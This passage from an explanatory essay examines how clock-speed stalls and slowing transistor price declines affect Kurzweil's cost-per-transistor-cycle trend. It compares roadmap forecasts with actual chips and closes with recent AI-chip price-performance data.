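Kurzweil also caught a mistake in Tuomi's arithmetic. Tuomi writes that prices falling 20 to 30 percent a year halve every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for something growing at those rates. A $100 computer that gets 30 percent cheaper each year costs $70 after one year and $49 after two, so its price halves in about 23 months. At 20 percent a year, it takes about 37 months. Kurzweil's example was a fall of 32 percent a year, which halves the price in just under 22 months, not 30.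 The correction brings Tuomi's evidence closer to Kurzweil's position, but the corrected halving times are still roughly two to three times 1.1 years.

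## How to extend it past 2005

Extending the chart requires newer figures for clock speed and transistor price, the two parts of the metric. Clock speed changes the result most because it stopped rising within two years of the end of Kurzweil's price data.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until the early 2000s, chipmakers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors can run faster at lower voltage without raising the power used per unit of chip area. Robert Dennard of IBM and several colleagues set it out in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to:

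capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the charge a circuit holds per volt, and it shrinks with the transistor. If each dimension shrinks by 30 percent, the transistor's area halves. If capacitance and voltage also fall by 30 percent and the clock runs 40 percent faster, the power per transistor halves (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

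The weak point is the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows quickly as designers lower the voltage at which it switches. Dennard and his colleagues had already warned that this sensitivity to voltage does not shrink with the transistor. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009), each manufacturing generation historically cut the voltage to 0.85 of its previous level, rather than 0.7, while clock speed doubled. With those numbers in the formula, power per unit of area roughly doubles every generation (0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2.1).

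Flamm describes how, by 2003 or 2004, chips could not get rid of the extra heat without expensive cooling. Intel and others gave up on designs that depended on faster clocks, and their next processors had lower clock speeds. The companies used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

Even if the clock and voltage both stay the same, power per unit of area rises about 43 percent with each generation (0.7 ÷ 0.49), and eventually some of the chip has to stay switched off. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". Flamm cites a projection that it could reach half of a chip's cores by 2018. On such a chip, the transistor cycles a buyer can use cost twice what the metric indicates.

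### Forecasts and measured speeds

The roadmap's early figures were not too high. Its figure for 2002 was 2.3 GHz, and *Intel Brings Hyper-Threading to the Desktop* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2002) reports that Intel was selling a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 for $637 by that November. An Intel press release (2004) lists a 3.40 GHz version that February. The Pentium 4 line ended at 3.8 GHz, and Flamm wrote in 2018 that 4 GHz had been Intel's top speed until very recently.

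| Year | Roadmap figure (GHz) | Fast Intel chips (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.3 | 3.06 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | about 4 |

The forecast for 2016 was therefore about seven times too high. Even IBM's mainframe processor, with advanced cooling, peaked at 5.5 GHz in 2012, less than half the roadmap's figure for 2010. Clock speeds rose from about 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002. Simply extrapolating that growth would have given an even less accurate forecast of 270 GHz by 2018.

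The roadmap's 2005 edition projected that clock speed would grow about 17 percent a year through 2022, in step with the speed of individual transistors. The 2007 edition restarted the series at 4.7 GHz and cut long-run growth to about 8 percent a year. *System Drivers* explains that packaging and cooling costs had held processors to about 120 watts, and that within that limit clock speed could rise by a factor of at most 1.25 per generation.

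This was still optimistic, since growth of 8 percent a year from 4.7 GHz gives 9.4 GHz in 2016, more than twice the actual speed. The 2011 edition appears to have lowered the rate to about 4 percent, although it also changed how it measured clock speed.

The roadmap set targets, so it would be unfair to call all of this a failure of prediction. The 2001 edition warned that the industry could hit a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems without known solutions, as early as 2003. Its clock speeds were based on the assumption that engineers would solve these problems.

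The table uses the formula for combining the two rates to show how the stall in clock speed affects Kurzweil's number. It keeps his halving time of 1.6 years for the transistor price and changes only the growth in clock speed.

| Growth in clock speed | Halving time (years) | Fall in cost over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's estimate, about 23% a year | 1.1 | 545-fold |
| 17% a year (2005 roadmap) | 1.2 | about 370-fold |
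| 8% a year (2007 roadmap) | 1.4 | about 160-fold |
| None | 1.6 | 76-fold |

When clock speed is flat, the cost per transistor cycle falls exactly as fast as the transistor price, so including clock speed no longer adds anything to the trend.

### The forecasts in Our World in Data

The old forecasts still circulated after the roadmap that produced them ended. They appeared in the clock-speed series from Our World in Data, and the student who copied the series mistook them for actual speeds. The student's exponential curve fitted well because the last eight points came from a forecast of exponential growth.

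Kurzweil's source note makes it easy to mistake the roadmap's projections for measurements. *Microprocessor Clock Speed* describes the roadmap figures as "Data from 2001–2016", although the book came out in 2005. Readers can catch the error by comparing the series with the chips on sale.

Our World in Data now has a chart for AI hardware that doesn't depend on clock speed. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots the peak number of 32-bit calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Most AI systems run on GPUs, or graphics processing units, which are chips that perform many calculations at once.

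### Transistor prices after 2002

The industry-average price of a transistor kept falling for several years after clock speeds stalled. Kurzweil's updated slides show a 60-million-fold fall from 1968 to 2008, which is about 26 halvings, or one every 1.55 years. If the price started at a dollar, it ended at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ dollars, a twelfth of Moore's figure for 2002, so it halved about every 1.7 years from 2002 to 2008.

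Dividing the 2008 price by a typical clock speed of 3 GHz gives:

1.7 × 10⁻⁸ dollars ÷ 3 × 10⁹ hertz = about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per transistor per hertz

The 2002 value was 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the cost fell about 15-fold in six years. At Kurzweil's rate it would have fallen 44-fold. The roadmap's clock speed for 2002 was too low, which exaggerates the drop. With the 3.06 GHz chip's clock speed instead, the drop is 12-fold and the halving time is 1.7 years.

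#### Evidence of a slowdown

Flamm breaks the manufacturing cost of a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of silicon area × area per transistor

For decades, the cost per area of silicon hardly rose, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips. The area per transistor halved with each generation, so a new generation every three years lowered the cost per transistor by about 21 percent a year, and one every two years lowered it by almost 30 percent. Both trends later weakened. The industry never made its planned move to 450-millimeter wafers, and Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014.

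Price declines slowed as well. Korean export prices for DRAM had been falling by roughly 30 percent a year or more, but they were about flat from late 2011 to late 2016. The official US price index for microprocessors fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s and only 3 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. Companies that pay others to make their chips, including Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, complained that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped a manufacturing generation for their graphics chips, and a Samsung marketing director said the company's newest process had raised the cost per transistor.

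Intel supplied the main evidence on the other side. At its 2015 investor meeting, it presented figures in which the cost per transistor fell faster with the latest generation, at 19 percent a year. But it had also revised the mid-2000s decline from about 30 percent a year in its 2012 figures to only 12 to 18 percent. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the density of transistors on real chips to a theoretical density. He also suggests that Intel could have been a genuine exception, because the fixed costs of new processes favor the largest manufacturers.

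The disagreement matters less than it seems for Kurzweil's chart, because neither version of Intel's figures stays close to the 35 percent annual fall that a halving time of 1.6 years requires. From 2004 to 2012, cost per transistor halved every 2.6 years by the earlier figures and every 4.2 years by the later ones. With clock speeds flat, Intel's manufacturing cost per transistor cycle halved at the same rates. The later figures continue to 2014 and give a halving time of four years for 2004 to 2014. These results extend the slope of Kurzweil's line but not its level, because they cover one company's costs, while his chart used prices from the whole industry.

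Estimates for two Nvidia AI chips allow a rough calculation for 2024. Club386's *Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPU is a snip at between $30k and $40k* cites Raymond James analysts' estimates that the B200 costs $6,000 to make and its predecessor, the H100, $3,320. The B200 has 208 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen AI GPU revealed*. The estimated cost per transistor therefore fell by 30 percent, from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ dollars. Nvidia announced the chips two years apart, so the halving time is a little under four years. Two estimates are weak evidence, particularly if they include memory and packaging, but this halving time is close to Intel's.

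### A 2002 processor and a recent AI chip

Comparing two products avoids using the industry average. Intel (2002) introduced the 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 at $562, with 55 million transistors. Its vector instructions handle four 32-bit numbers at a time, allowing a peak of four operations per clock cycle.

Club386 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an approximate price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200. The table uses the midpoint. FPSBench's *NVIDIA B200* lists 18,944 arithmetic units and a top clock speed of 1,965 MHz. Each unit can do a multiplication and an addition every cycle, so the chip can do 37,888 operations per cycle.

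| | Pentium 4 (2002) | B200 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $562 | $35,000 | 62 times higher |
| Transistors | 55 million | 208 billion | 3,800 times more |
| Clock speed | 2.4 GHz | 1.965 GHz | 18% lower |
| 32-bit operations per second | 9.6 billion | 74.5 trillion | 7,800 times more |
| Cost per transistor cycle ($/transistor/Hz) | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 50 times lower |
| 32-bit operations per second per dollar | 17 million | 2.1 billion | 125 times higher |

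Arithmetic per dollar improved 2.5 times as much as the metric. The uncertain price of the B200 doesn't affect that ratio, because it enters both measures equally. The two are linked by how much arithmetic each transistor does:

operations per second per dollar = operations per transistor per cycle ÷ cost per transistor cycle

The Pentium 4 can perform one 32-bit operation per cycle for every 14 million transistors, and the B200 can perform one for every 5.5 million. A desktop processor devotes most of its transistors to cache and to circuits that speed up a single stream of instructions. A GPU repeats a simple arithmetic unit thousands of times, and the programmer has to divide the work among the units. This design avoids the diminishing returns of Pollack's rule when the work divides easily. In other programs the extra units sit idle, and a B200 could well be slower than an ordinary processor.

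Comparing at 32 bits understates the difference for AI, because much of the B200's arithmetic capacity is in circuits for shorter numbers. Tom's Hardware reports 20 quadrillion operations per second, about 270 times the chip's 32-bit rate, but these are operations on 4-bit numbers, which take far less work to multiply than 32-bit ones.

Both improvements are far smaller than the roughly million-fold drop in cost that Kurzweil's rate would produce in 22 years. Part of the gap arises because the B200's price includes a large amount of fast memory and is almost six times the estimated cost of making the chip. Correcting for inflation would also raise both improvements by about three-quarters. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the 20,000-fold gap.

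The example also shows why chip prices don't belong on Kurzweil's line. At $35,000, the B200 costs 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ dollars per transistor, nearly the same as the industry average for 2002 and ten times the average for 2008. Adding it to his series would make it look as if transistors had hardly gotten cheaper in two decades.

### Price-performance of AI chips

The best current figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, gives the same rate.

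Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven, but a longer comparison supports the average. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the generation that includes the B200. Over the longer period, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar in about nine years, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

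Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which are the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The Pentium 4 performed about 300 million bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar, and the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 performed 1.4 trillion. That is a gain of about 4,600-fold, or a doubling every 1.9 years. The growth is much faster than at 32 bits because bit-operations count the circuits for short numbers.

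Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits the chips' improvement to designs specialized for AI as well as to extra transistors. The 2.3-year trend is for 16-bit numbers, and Rahman finds that shorter number formats and dedicated matrix circuits brought further gains. Cost per transistor cycle does not measure these design gains. Epoch AI's 1.7 years is close to Kurzweil's 1.6 years for transistor price only by coincidence.

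Ordinary processors kept improving, but more slowly. Flamm finds that the performance of Intel's desktop chips on integer programs rose 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, with almost none of the gain coming from higher clock speeds. In *40 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Karl Rupp attributes the continuing gains on single tasks to better power management, including brief increases in clock speed when the chip has power to spare.

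### What Kurzweil and Jurvetson plot now

Kurzweil does not appear to have updated the transistor-cycle chart. His later slides extend the price series, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) returns to calculations per second per dollar, the other measure from his 2005 book. That measure is easier to extend because each new point requires only one machine's speed and price, while the transistor-cycle chart needs an estimate of the total number of transistors the industry shipped. The source note for the calculations chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, lists histories and descriptions of individual computers.

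Jurvetson maintains a version of the same chart, which he presents in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023). A later update covers 128 years and a 10²¹-fold gain, or a doubling every 1.8 years on average. It plots the best machines of each period, moving from Intel's processors to GPUs and then to specialized AI chips, and omits the many that fall below the line. This chart too mixes a forecast with its data, since its last point is a prediction for 2026.
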